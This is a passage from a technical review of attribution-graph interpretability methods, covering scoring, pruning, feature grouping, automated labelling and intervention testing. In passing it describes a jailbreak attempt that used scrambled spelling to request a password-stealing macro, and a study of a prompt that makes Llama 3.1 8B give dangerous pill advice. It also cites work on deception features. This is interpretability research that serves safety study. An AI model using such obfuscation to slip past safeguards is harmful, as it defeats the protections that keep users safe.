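
where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the layers, so no path can return to where it began. The short formula holds because multiplying $I + A + A^2 + \cdots$ by $I - A$ cancels every term except $I$. It lets a computer find the total with one matrix inversion, without listing the paths.

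A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output token's row of $B$. If the graph has several output tokens, the node's influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by each token's probability. The paper's written description of this step is correct, but its pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the weights in the wrong order, which would give every node an influence of zero.

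Taking absolute values removes the sign of each edge. Suppose a feature receives 10 from one source and −8 from another, for a total of 2. Their shares are 0.56 and 0.44, so both count as important, although one promotes the feature and the other suppresses it. Influence measures only the size of a node's effect, so the researcher has to check the original edges for its direction. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but that would hide suppression altogether.

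They checked the influence measure on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and recording how much the model's predictions changed. Influence tracked these changes most closely, followed by direct edges to the output and then feature activity. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep.

### An invented example

A small graph with made-up numbers illustrates the calculation. The output "Austin" receives 0.5 of its input from a Texas feature, 0.3 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.2 from an error node. The Texas feature receives 0.7 from the token "Dallas" and 0.3 from an error node. The "say a capital" feature receives 0.9 from the token "capital" and 0.1 from an error node. These shares are normalised, so they sum to 1 for each of the three receiving nodes.

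| Node | Strength of its path to "Austin" | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| "say a capital" feature | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| token "Dallas" | 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.35 |
| token "capital" | 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.27 |
| error into "Austin" | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| error into Texas | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| error into "say a capital" | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.03 |

Each node here has only one path to the output. If "Dallas" had a direct edge to "Austin" as well, its influence would include the strength of that path.

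Every path can be traced back to an input token or an error node, because only these have no incoming edges. The two tokens have a combined influence of 0.62 and the three error nodes 0.38, for a total of 1.

### Replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt tokens, which is 0.62 in the example. An error node anywhere along a route subtracts its full share of that route's influence, so the score is higher when the graph explains complete routes from the prompt to the answer.

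The completeness score looks at one step at a time. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of each node's input edges that come from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. "Austin" has a weight of 1 because it is the output, and 0.8 of its input is explained. Texas has a weight of 0.5 with 0.7 explained, and "say a capital" has a weight of 0.3 with 0.9 explained. The score is

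$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.9}{1 + 0.5 + 0.3} = \frac{1.42}{1.8} \approx 0.79.$$

This calculation counts only nodes that have inputs, which is the natural way to read the definition. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs to explain. A program that included them in the average as fully explained would give 2.42/2.8, or about 0.86, for the same graph. Completeness scores from different software are therefore comparable only if they follow the same convention.

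Completeness is usually higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. A node with 80% of its input explained scores 0.8 regardless of the rest of the path, whereas the replacement score multiplies the losses along the path. If every node had 80% of its input explained, a two-step path would keep 64% of its strength and a four-step path 41%. This compounding probably accounts for much of the gap between the two graphs for "Examiner interviews are available via". Completeness was nearly equal, at 0.78 with per-layer transcoders and 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder, but the replacement scores were 0.37 and 0.61, as one would expect if the per-layer graph had longer paths.

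Both scores depend on more than how accurately the units reconstruct the model's activity. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* compared three sets of autoencoder features on 300 conversations, and the set that scored best on both had a slightly higher reconstruction error than one of the others. The scores also don't measure how easy a graph is to understand. A graph that included every neuron would have no error nodes and would score 1 on both, but would be far too large to read.

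Other work uses the same words for different quantities. Arora and colleagues measure completeness by disabling a circuit and checking how much of the behaviour survives, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Neuronpedia calculates both scores for the part of a graph that a user has selected. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these scores count only influence that flows through features the user has grouped. A low score may mean that the user did not select important nodes, even if the transcoder captured them well.

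### Pruning the graph

Each edge must run to a later layer and cannot run to an earlier position, so the 2,800 features in the 12-token example could have roughly two million edges among them. Most of these edges have little effect on the output.

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first. They rank the nodes by influence and keep them from the top of the list as long as their combined influence is at most 80% of the total. In the invented graph, the total influence is 1.8. Texas, "Dallas", "say a capital" and "capital" together have 1.42, or 79%. The next node, the error that feeds "Austin", would bring the total to 90%, so the procedure drops it and the two smaller error nodes.

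The pruned graph contains no error nodes, even though errors accounted for 38% of the influence before pruning. Pruning can therefore make an incomplete graph look complete. To avoid this, researchers need to score the graph before pruning it or, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they compare pruning thresholds, count everything they removed as error.

The algorithm prunes edges next. It recalculates each node's input shares using only the remaining nodes, then multiplies each edge's share by the influence of its target, or by the target's probability if the target is an output token. An edge that supplies half the input of an important feature therefore ranks above one that supplies all the input of a negligible feature. The algorithm keeps the highest-ranking edges that together make up 98% of the total score. In the invented graph, it keeps all four remaining edges because even the weakest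 contributes almost a fifth of the total.

*circuit-tracer* uses the same defaults of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, which users can change. With these settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically kept about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They chose the thresholds by hand and describe them as an arbitrary compromise between keeping important paths and producing a readable graph.

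The prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", shows the downside of the compromise. Here, completeness counts the pruned nodes as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by only 0.04. Pruning it from 137 to 55 removes 82 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.13, and removing another 28 lowers it by almost as much again. The default graph, with 55 nodes, is a reasonable place to start for a researcher who wants an overview. A researcher who wants to claim that a certain step is missing from the model's computation should check the larger graphs first, because the default graph leaves 30% of the weighted input unexplained and the step may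 be in that part. These figures come from one prompt, and the best threshold may differ for another.

### Signs of a poor graph

The clearest warning sign is that most of the nodes above a prompt's tokens are error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for a password-stealing office macro, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past the model's safeguards. The model refused, and its graph contained features related to refusal at the start of the reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to anything in the request. They suggest the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike ordinary prompts. This is a particular problem for safety research, which often studies unusual inputs.

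A graph can also have a good overall score and still leave an important step unexplained. If most of the input to a Texas feature came from error nodes, the researcher would know that the feature helped to produce "Austin" but not what had activated it. Checking the error share of each important node takes little time and shows where these gaps are. On long prompts, researchers can also check how many features the software left untraced, because those can make a graph look worse than the transcoder is.

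A graph can have few errors and still omit an important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B of three. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the words after "(B)" in the question, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that selection happened through attention. A suspiciously short route from a token in the prompt to the same token in the answer often has this cause, and neither score detects it.

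The scores also don't apply to the simplified diagrams that accompany most published findings. Researchers draw these diagrams by picking out a few groups of nodes from a pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score their diagrams because they had left out features that were uninteresting but necessary for the model to produce its answer, such as those that recognise an addition prompt as a maths problem.

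## Labelling and grouping features, by hand and by machine

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To turn it into an explanation, a researcher has to work out what the important features represent, which of them have the same function and how they connect. In 2025 people did nearly all of this by hand, and several groups have since tried to automate it.

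### Reading a graph by hand

The researcher explores the graph in an interactive display. Clicking on a feature shows passages that activated it strongly, others that activated it more weakly, and the tokens it most promotes or suppresses. Researchers often start from the predicted token and work backwards. On the Dallas prompt, the researcher would look for the features that promoted "Austin", then for whatever activated those features, and so on back to the words of the prompt.

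Features at the two ends of the graph are the easiest to label. Input features, common in early layers, are active on a specific word or a few closely related ones. Output features, common in late layers, promote a specific next token, and researchers give them labels such as "say Austin". A Texas input feature is active on the word itself, while a "say Texas" feature is active just before the word is likely to appear. Features between the two ends are more abstract. Their example texts may have no word in common, so researchers also have to consider the features they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model but generally found human labels more reliable.

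Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes. Such a reader usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing it can take longer. These are the impressions of people who had built the tools and used them for months, and they apply only to prompts on which the method works.

### Supernodes

Many features in a graph have nearly the same role. In the acronym example "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features promoted the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treated them as one unit, which they call a supernode.

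They had no single rule for forming supernodes. Depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate, they grouped features that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar tokens or had similar connections. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. A member could also have other meanings. For example, one feature in their "Michael Jordan" group was more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

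The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average. If $S$ is the source group and $T$ the target group, its strength is

$$E_{S\to T} = \frac{\sum_{i\in T} f_i \sum_{j\in S} A_{ij}}{\sum_{i\in T} f_i},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$'s input that comes from feature $j$, and $f_i$ is the share of feature $i$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose a Texas group has two features. One gets 60% of its input from Dallas features and the rest from elsewhere outside the group, so its weight is 1. The other gets 80% of its input from the first Texas feature and 20% from Dallas features, so its weight is only 0.2. The edge from Dallas to Texas is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 1.2, or about 0.53, whereas a plain average would give 0.40. The weighting stops a feature that mostly repeats another member of its group from making the connection look weak.

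### Where judgement enters

Researchers need supernodes partly because transcoders tend to divide concepts too finely, a problem known as feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder therefore captures more of the model's computation but leaves researchers with more features to group.

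Splitting can also leave gaps in what the broader features cover. A feature for American cities may not respond to New York or Los Angeles because narrower features respond to them instead, so the label "US cities" would be wrong for two of the most important cases. Splitting also makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, since each may activate different features from the same family.

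Even an expert can mislabel a feature when working from example texts. For addition, the researchers could check their labels exactly by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting when each feature was active. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts. One feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Because a 5 came next in the examples, they had thought it represented any sum ending in 5, which would include 7 + 8. They point out that the errors must be much worse among the dozens of slightly different features related to refusal, where no one can list every possible input.

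They also tried to group features automatically, by the similarity of their decoder vectors or by their connections in the graph, but no method produced the full range of groupings they needed. They did not measure how good their own groupings were. Lindsey and colleagues describe their published diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications", but they fixed their labels and groups before running any interventions, so they could not adjust a group afterwards to fit the result.

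### Three ways to automate the grouping

A feature's example texts come from all over the internet, so they may reveal little about its role in a particular prompt. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, revised 2026, first posted November 2025) instead tests each feature on sentences similar to the original prompt. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five short "probe prompts" about them. The software then records where each feature is most active in each sentence.

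On the Dallas prompt, for example, one feature was most active on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On the probe prompts it was most active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital", so the software labelled it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules assign every feature one of four roles: a detector for one word, a detector for a broader concept, a marker of a relationship, or a promoter of a coming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher can trace any assignment to the rule that produced it. However, Birardi and Paulo tuned the rules' thresholds on a few trial graphs and didn't test how much the groups depend on them.

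*ADAG*, from April 2026, groups neurons by what they do across a set of related prompts. For each neuron it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. Two neurons are similar only if both of these profiles match. If the similarities are $a$ and $b$, with negative values set to zero, the combined score is

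$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

With similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. It keeps apart neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. When the researchers divided neurons from a set of state-capital questions into 64 groups, almost no pair within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with about 10% of pairs under k-means, a standard clustering method. The researchers still had to choose the number of groups by hand.

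*ADAG* labels a group by having one language model propose descriptions and another predict the group's profile from each description alone. It keeps the description that produces the best predictions.

The simplest design gives all the grouping decisions to a language model. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, asked GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then sorted the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the remaining features in batches of 50, and reviewed the result to merge or remove groups. Its instructions were to keep "Texas" apart from "say Texas" and to leave out features that only track grammar. It was not given a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its connections.

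### How the groups compare with human ones

Patel and colleagues compared their automatic groups with those that people had made for 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B. The prompts included analogies, small sums and grammar questions. A language model wrote a description of every group. A judge model then had to pick the group's member from ten feature descriptions and, in a second test, pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

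| Grouping | Features per group | Correct feature | Correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups' large advantage on the feature test is weak evidence, because the software formed them from the same kind of feature descriptions that the judge had to match. People may have grouped features for reasons missing from those descriptions, such as their connections in the graph. The text test has less of this problem, and on it the automatic and human groups scored about equally. Two other judge models gave similar results. So the automatic groups were about as coherent as human ones, but the comparison didn't measure whether people's own labels were better, since it replaced them with new descriptions.

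*ADAG* compared an expert's labels with a language model's, using eight groups of features that researchers had earlier picked by hand for the Dallas question. It scored each label by the correlation between the group's actual profile and the profile another model predicted from the label. For the words that activate a group, the expert scored 0.779 and the language model 0.774. For the group's effect on the answer, they scored 0.648 and 0.812. But the language model's labels were the best of 20 attempts, picked with the same measure, so some of its lead may come from having more tries.

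Probe prompting put 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, whereas the human annotator of the Neuronpedia version put 21 into five. Its version scored 0.83 for completeness, compared with 0.70 for the human one, and 0.53 for replacement, compared with 0.30. Because ungrouped features don't count towards these scores, a version with over 20 times as many grouped features should score higher even if its groups are no better.

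A more useful test is whether intervening on the groups changes the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo took questions about the 49 states other than Texas, suppressed the features for the state in the question and added those for Texas. The model switched its answer to Austin in 40 of 49 cases with automatically grouped Texas features and in 38 with human-grouped ones. Choosing the most influential features regardless of meaning worked in at most six cases, and random features never worked. The human groups covered only Texas, so the software supplied the features to suppress in both conditions.

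The success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 72.8% for all pairs of states, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. These rates are best cases, because a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the researchers searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. Some combinations also included features that directly promote the new answer. Strengthening a "say Austin" group can make the model output Austin whether or not it normally reaches that answer through Texas.

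### Known steps and unknown ones

Automation works well for finding an intermediate step that researchers already expect. Patel and colleagues ran their software on 100 questions that asked for the capital of the state or country containing a given city or landmark. It formed a group for the correct state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the feature was present but the software had not grouped it, and in the third it was missing from the pruned graph. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

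On the same questions, the software placed 60% of transcoder features in groups but only 22% of neurons. For Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest this is because many neurons don't represent a clear concept. Another likely reason is that the neuron graphs were over three times as large, so they probably included more units of little relevance.

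The software is also cheap, at about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with around 585. Annotating 1,000 small graphs would cost about $50, whereas a person who needed one to two hours per graph would spend 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Probe prompting is slower, at 14 to 24 minutes per graph on one modest chip, but needs little human time.

Low cost makes it possible to search for mechanisms nobody has thought to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. Another language model, GPT-5.4, rated each graph for signs of hidden steps, competing answers or other unexpected structure. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs for human review and found two interesting.

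One of these passages was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", for which the model predicted "Fork". Several groups of features related to rivers, although the passage doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest it was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the river features could simply have helped the model recall the next word. The other passage was about a film and stopped at "Academy Award for Best", where the model predicted "Animated". The graph had separate groups for several award categories, which suggests that the model was promoting several possible answers at once.

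The researchers reviewed only ten graphs, so no one knows how many interesting ones the ratings missed. The groups and ratings also depended on written labels, so a person is unlikely to see a graph if a label hides its mechanism.

### Why the labels failed on arithmetic

Arithmetic is an example of this. Earlier work had found that models add numbers along separate routes, one for the last digit and another for the rough size of the answer. Patel and colleagues ran their software on about 200 addition problems and had a language model sort the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. Only 12 names described a step of arithmetic, such as carrying. About 65% named a symbol in the problem, such as a digit or plus sign, and 29% meant something like "say a number". Nothing in the graph for 60 + 90 suggested how the model got from the two numbers to the first digit of the answer.

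The most likely cause is the evidence the software used. In ordinary text, a feature that helps to add two digits may be active on dates, prices and page numbers, so a description based on five passages will be something like "digits in years". Ameisen and colleagues made the same kind of mistake when they labelled addition features from text alone, and corrected it by testing the features on sums. The connections in the graph might also have helped, since a feature that combines two digits receives input from both.

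However, some of the missing steps may not have been in the graphs. The earlier findings came mainly from other models, and Patel and colleagues don't report a human reading of the same Gemma graphs. In their two published examples, the graph explains only the first digit of the answer, and the route that works out the last digit matters little for the first.

Even so, the arithmetic groups did well on the coherence tests. On a sample of 20 graphs, the judge picked the correct feature 87% of the time and the correct texts 70%. A group called "plus sign" can easily pass both tests if all its features respond to plus signs, but the interesting question may be what those features do next. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals the structure of the computation.

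### Does automation remove the bottleneck?

Changing a group's activity is a stronger test than coherence, and it can also expose misleading labels. *ADAG* examined a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B give dangerous advice about taking pills. Normally, 28% of the model's answers were harmful. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label would suggest. But switching off "medication safety deflection" reduced it to zero, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it to 56%, the opposite of what those labels suggest. The software had found three groups that clearly affect the answer, but it had described two of them poorly.

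Labels can also make unimportant groups look meaningful. On the Dallas question, *ADAG* found a few groups whose removal changed the answer in the expected way. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Most groups had little effect when removed, including ones with specific names such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids".

Automation has therefore removed much of the work of sorting features, but researchers still have to decide whether the result explains the model's answer. A researcher can use the software to get a first version of a graph, or to choose which of many graphs to read. Before making a claim about a mechanism, the researcher needs to check the labels of the key groups, follow the connections between them and test them on the model. None of the three projects measured whether people reach a correct explanation faster with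 automatic labels. Addition would be a good subject for such a study, because a researcher can check the label of each feature against every sum.

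## Testing a graph by changing the model's activity

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model to test how closely its steps match those of the replacement, a property they call "mechanistic faithfulness". A graph built from neurons, like those of Arora and colleagues, needs the same test because it still treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed, even though it involves no transcoder.

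*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a laboratory organism that biologists study in place of another species. Conclusions carry over only if the two are alike in the relevant way, and the paper criticizes researchers for seldom testing this. It also objects that matching outputs is a purely behavioural standard. That objection applies to how researchers train transcoders, but interventions are a stricter test because they compare how the two models react to a disturbance inside them.

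### Right answers by the wrong steps

A replacement can reproduce a network's outputs while computing them differently. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to copy a small network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. The network has one neuron for each number's positive values and one for its negative values, and a transcoder normally finds the same solution. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a feature that recognised the whole list and produced all three outputs. This solution has a lower sparsity penalty because it uses one active feature instead of three.

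The original network doesn't treat that list differently from any other, so a graph containing the new feature would wrongly suggest that the network had memorised the answer. This kind of error matters for the Dallas prompt, where researchers want to know whether the model memorised the answer or worked it out. Olah removed the feature by also training the transcoder to respond to small input changes as the original network does, though some other features came out slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary.

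Cross-layer transcoders can also merge separate steps, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). Its example is a hand-built network with four inputs. The first layer checks whether the first two inputs differ and whether the last two differ, and the second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's output perfectly using only first-layer features, so its graph had one step where the network has two. Disabling the second layer's neuron stops the network from giving the right answer, which a reader of the graph would not expect.

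### Constrained patching

A researcher can suppress a feature, amplify it, or suppress it and add another in its place. If the graph is right, suppressing a Texas feature should weaken the features it supports and make "Austin" less likely. Replacing the Texas features with another state's should make that state's capital more likely.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researcher has to decide where to change it. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use constrained patching. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the output of every MLP layer. They then choose a new activity for the feature and a last layer for the intervention. Up to that layer, they replace each recorded MLP output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ with

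$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} + (a_s' - a_s)\,\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell},$$

where $a_s$ is the feature's original activity, $a_s'$ its new activity and $\mathbf{d}_s^{\ell}$ the vector it writes at layer $\ell$. Changing an activity of 4 to −4, for example, subtracts eight times this vector. The MLP layers up to the chosen point can't react to the change, because their outputs are fixed in advance. After that point, the original MLP layers run normally on the altered residual stream. The researcher uses the transcoder to read the activity of later features from this stream, and compares them and the logits with the first run.

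Adding the feature's vector at every layer while the model runs can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes one unit at layer 2 and one at layer 3, and in the original model layer 3 produces its unit in response to what layer 2 wrote. If the researcher adds a unit at layer 2, layer 3 produces its own unit in response. If the researcher also adds the feature's unit at layer 3, that layer's contribution is two units instead of one. Over many layers the excess can become large. Constrained patching avoids this by preventing layer 3 from responding.

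The drawback is that the result depends on the last layer chosen for the intervention. Stopping early leaves out whatever the feature writes to later layers, while stopping late prevents the features in between from reacting. An intervention that covered every layer would leave nothing of the original model to test. In the acronym example that ends in "DAG", the features for "Analytics" act mostly through "say" features at layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the intervention extended towards the final layer.

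Their alternative, iterative patching, changes one feature, recalculates the features that read from the altered stream, adds their new outputs, and continues to the last chosen layer. The original model then computes the remaining layers from the result. Iterative patching captures indirect effects within the chosen layers that constrained patching suppresses. But the transcoder calculates those effects, so they are not an independent check on it, and its errors accumulate with each recalculation. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing particular connections.

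### Which results count as evidence

Suppose that, according to a graph, feature A activates feature B, B activates feature C, and C makes the model more likely to output a certain token. A reads at layer 1, B at layer 6 and C at layer 10. B has an activity of 5, of which 3 comes from A. C has an activity of 6, of which 4 comes from B.

The researcher sets A to zero in layers 1 to 5. B should fall from 5 to 2, and it almost certainly will, because the researcher has subtracted exactly what A writes, attention is fixed, and no MLP layer before B can react. The result therefore follows from the same arithmetic that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say this effect comes "for free".

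The effect on C tests the graph. If B has lost three-fifths of its activity, its contribution to C should fall from 4 to 1.6, and C should fall from 6 to 3.6. This happens only if the original MLP layers between B and C respond to the altered stream as the transcoder's features would. If C doesn't change, the graph may be wrong about the connection, or some previously inactive part of the model may have compensated. If C falls but the token becomes no less likely, the problem lies in the last step, from C to the token.

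Researchers can also test a graph's prediction that something will not change. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the graph showed separate routes to "basketball" from his name and from the word "sport". Suppressing the features on either route greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but affected those on the other route much less, as expected if the routes are separate.

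Interventions can also support only part of a hypothesis. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, changing rhyme features in the larger Qwen-3 models changed the rhyme they produced, but the researchers found no strong sign that the models adjusted the preceding words to fit that rhyme.

### How well graphs predict the model's response

To estimate how reliable graphs are in general, not just for a few chosen connections, Ameisen and colleagues took graphs for 20 prompts, switched off every feature in turn, and recorded how much each later feature changed relative to its original activity. They then compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair of features. The average Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72.

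The result shows that a graph is a good guide to which features are worth testing, but it is weaker evidence for any single connection. The comparison ignored whether effects were positive or negative, because influence has no sign, and it correlated rankings, which doesn't test whether the predicted sizes were right. It also included direct connections, where much of the agreement is built in.

A second experiment compared the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers disturbed both models in the same way at one token position, by changing an earlier feature or adding a vector to the residual stream, and kept attention fixed. They then measured how each model's activity changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

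These two figures fit together. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the change in the original model, $\mathbf{v}$ the change in the replacement and $\theta$ the angle between them, and the two changes are equally large, then

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{u}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{u}\|^2} = 2 - 2\cos\theta = 2 - 1.6 = 0.4.$$

One layer after a disturbance, the replacement model could get the size of the change about right but its direction wrong by about 37 degrees. The figures for size and direction are both averages, so individual cases will differ.

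The errors grew over later layers. The direction of the change became less accurate gradually, but its size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement model keeps normalisation fixed, whereas the original rescales its residual stream after a disturbance. Larger transcoders did worse on size and perhaps slightly worse on direction, though they reproduced the model's ordinary activity more accurately. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller squared error than CLTs after one layer, but in the largest ones errors then built up slightly faster.

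Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these results seem to conflict with their case studies, where interventions usually had the expected effects. But the case studies were an easier test, because the researchers usually changed a whole group of features and checked whether other groups and the answer moved in the right direction. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level". A connection between features a few layers apart therefore deserves more trust than a long chain, unless someone has tested the chain itself.

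### Strong interventions and convenient layers

Setting a feature to zero often has too little effect to change the model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues commonly reverse its activity, for example from 4 to −4, or make it even more negative. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature in the "say _A" group barely affected the answer, and they needed −5 times its original activity to see an effect. When they add a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often make it much stronger than it normally gets.

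This weakens the evidence, because a transcoder feature is never negative when the model runs normally. If reversing a feature changes the answer but removing it doesn't, the reversed vector may be acting as a new signal. Likewise, adding a feature at unusual strength might force an answer that its normal activity would only slightly favour. Ameisen and colleagues reply that their interventions probably capture only part of a mechanism, even when the graph describes it correctly, so they have to overcompensate. Constrained patching does leave out whatever a feature writes after the last chosen layer, which partly supports this reply. But Ameisen and colleagues also call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. Reporting the effect of simply removing the feature alongside that of the stronger intervention would help readers judge the result.

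The most effective intervention strength can vary widely. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) applied Anthropic's rhyme-changing intervention to small open models and noted that the original experiment was reported without a numerical strength. Across seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the most effective strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one combination, adding one feature raised the target word's probability to 3.5 times its normal value, while adding a different feature raised it to 33,860 times. Even then, the probability was only about 0.9%, because the word had been so unlikely to begin with. A ratio reported without the underlying probability can therefore make a tiny effect look large.

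Ameisen and colleagues also typically try several choices of last layer and report the one with the largest effect. Searching makes sense because no single layer suits every feature, but the best of many results will look stronger than a typical one. Researchers could instead use the graph to choose the layer before running the test, or report the results for every layer they try.

Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed during the intervention because their graphs don't explain how attention patterns form. This makes the intervention a fair test of the graph, but it can't show whether the graph's assumption of fixed attention matters. In normal operation, removing a feature might change which earlier words the model attends to, and this could strengthen or cancel the effect. Repeating the test with attention free to change would show whether the effect persists when the model runs normally.

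### Dead salmon and random controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, citing cases in which common methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit searches, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

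One of its own experiments used BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from each layer's activity whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the classifiers for the middle layers did significantly better than their random-weight counterparts. The researchers explain that the words themselves already carry much of this information, which survives processing by random weights.

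None of these experiments tested attribution graphs, and a network with random weights would not answer "Austin". Changing an answer to a predicted alternative is also less likely to happen by accident than finding a correlation. The paper exempts exploratory work, which would cover using a graph to get ideas but not claiming that the model uses a certain mechanism. Features with sensible labels are not enough to support that claim.

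The paper's other objection is that several explanations may fit the same results. Its example is a network with two internal units, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off one unit changes nothing, because the other is enough. A researcher who only removed units could conclude that the network uses A alone, B alone or both. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the output 1, and so does setting B to 1, which shows that the network uses both. Language models often have parallel routes too, so adding or swapping features can reveal a route that suppression would miss. In a large model, though, researchers may not know which combination of changes would distinguish between the possible explanations.

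A good control for a feature intervention is to repeat it with random groups of features. These should match the real group in number, layers and strength, and the researcher should search for the best layer in the same way for all of them. If $k$ of $B$ random groups do at least as well as the real one, the paper's formula for comparisons with randomised networks can be used here too:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

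If none of 20 random groups does as well, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) compared its deception features with random groups of the same size. Birardi and Paulo's state-swapping experiment also included a random control.

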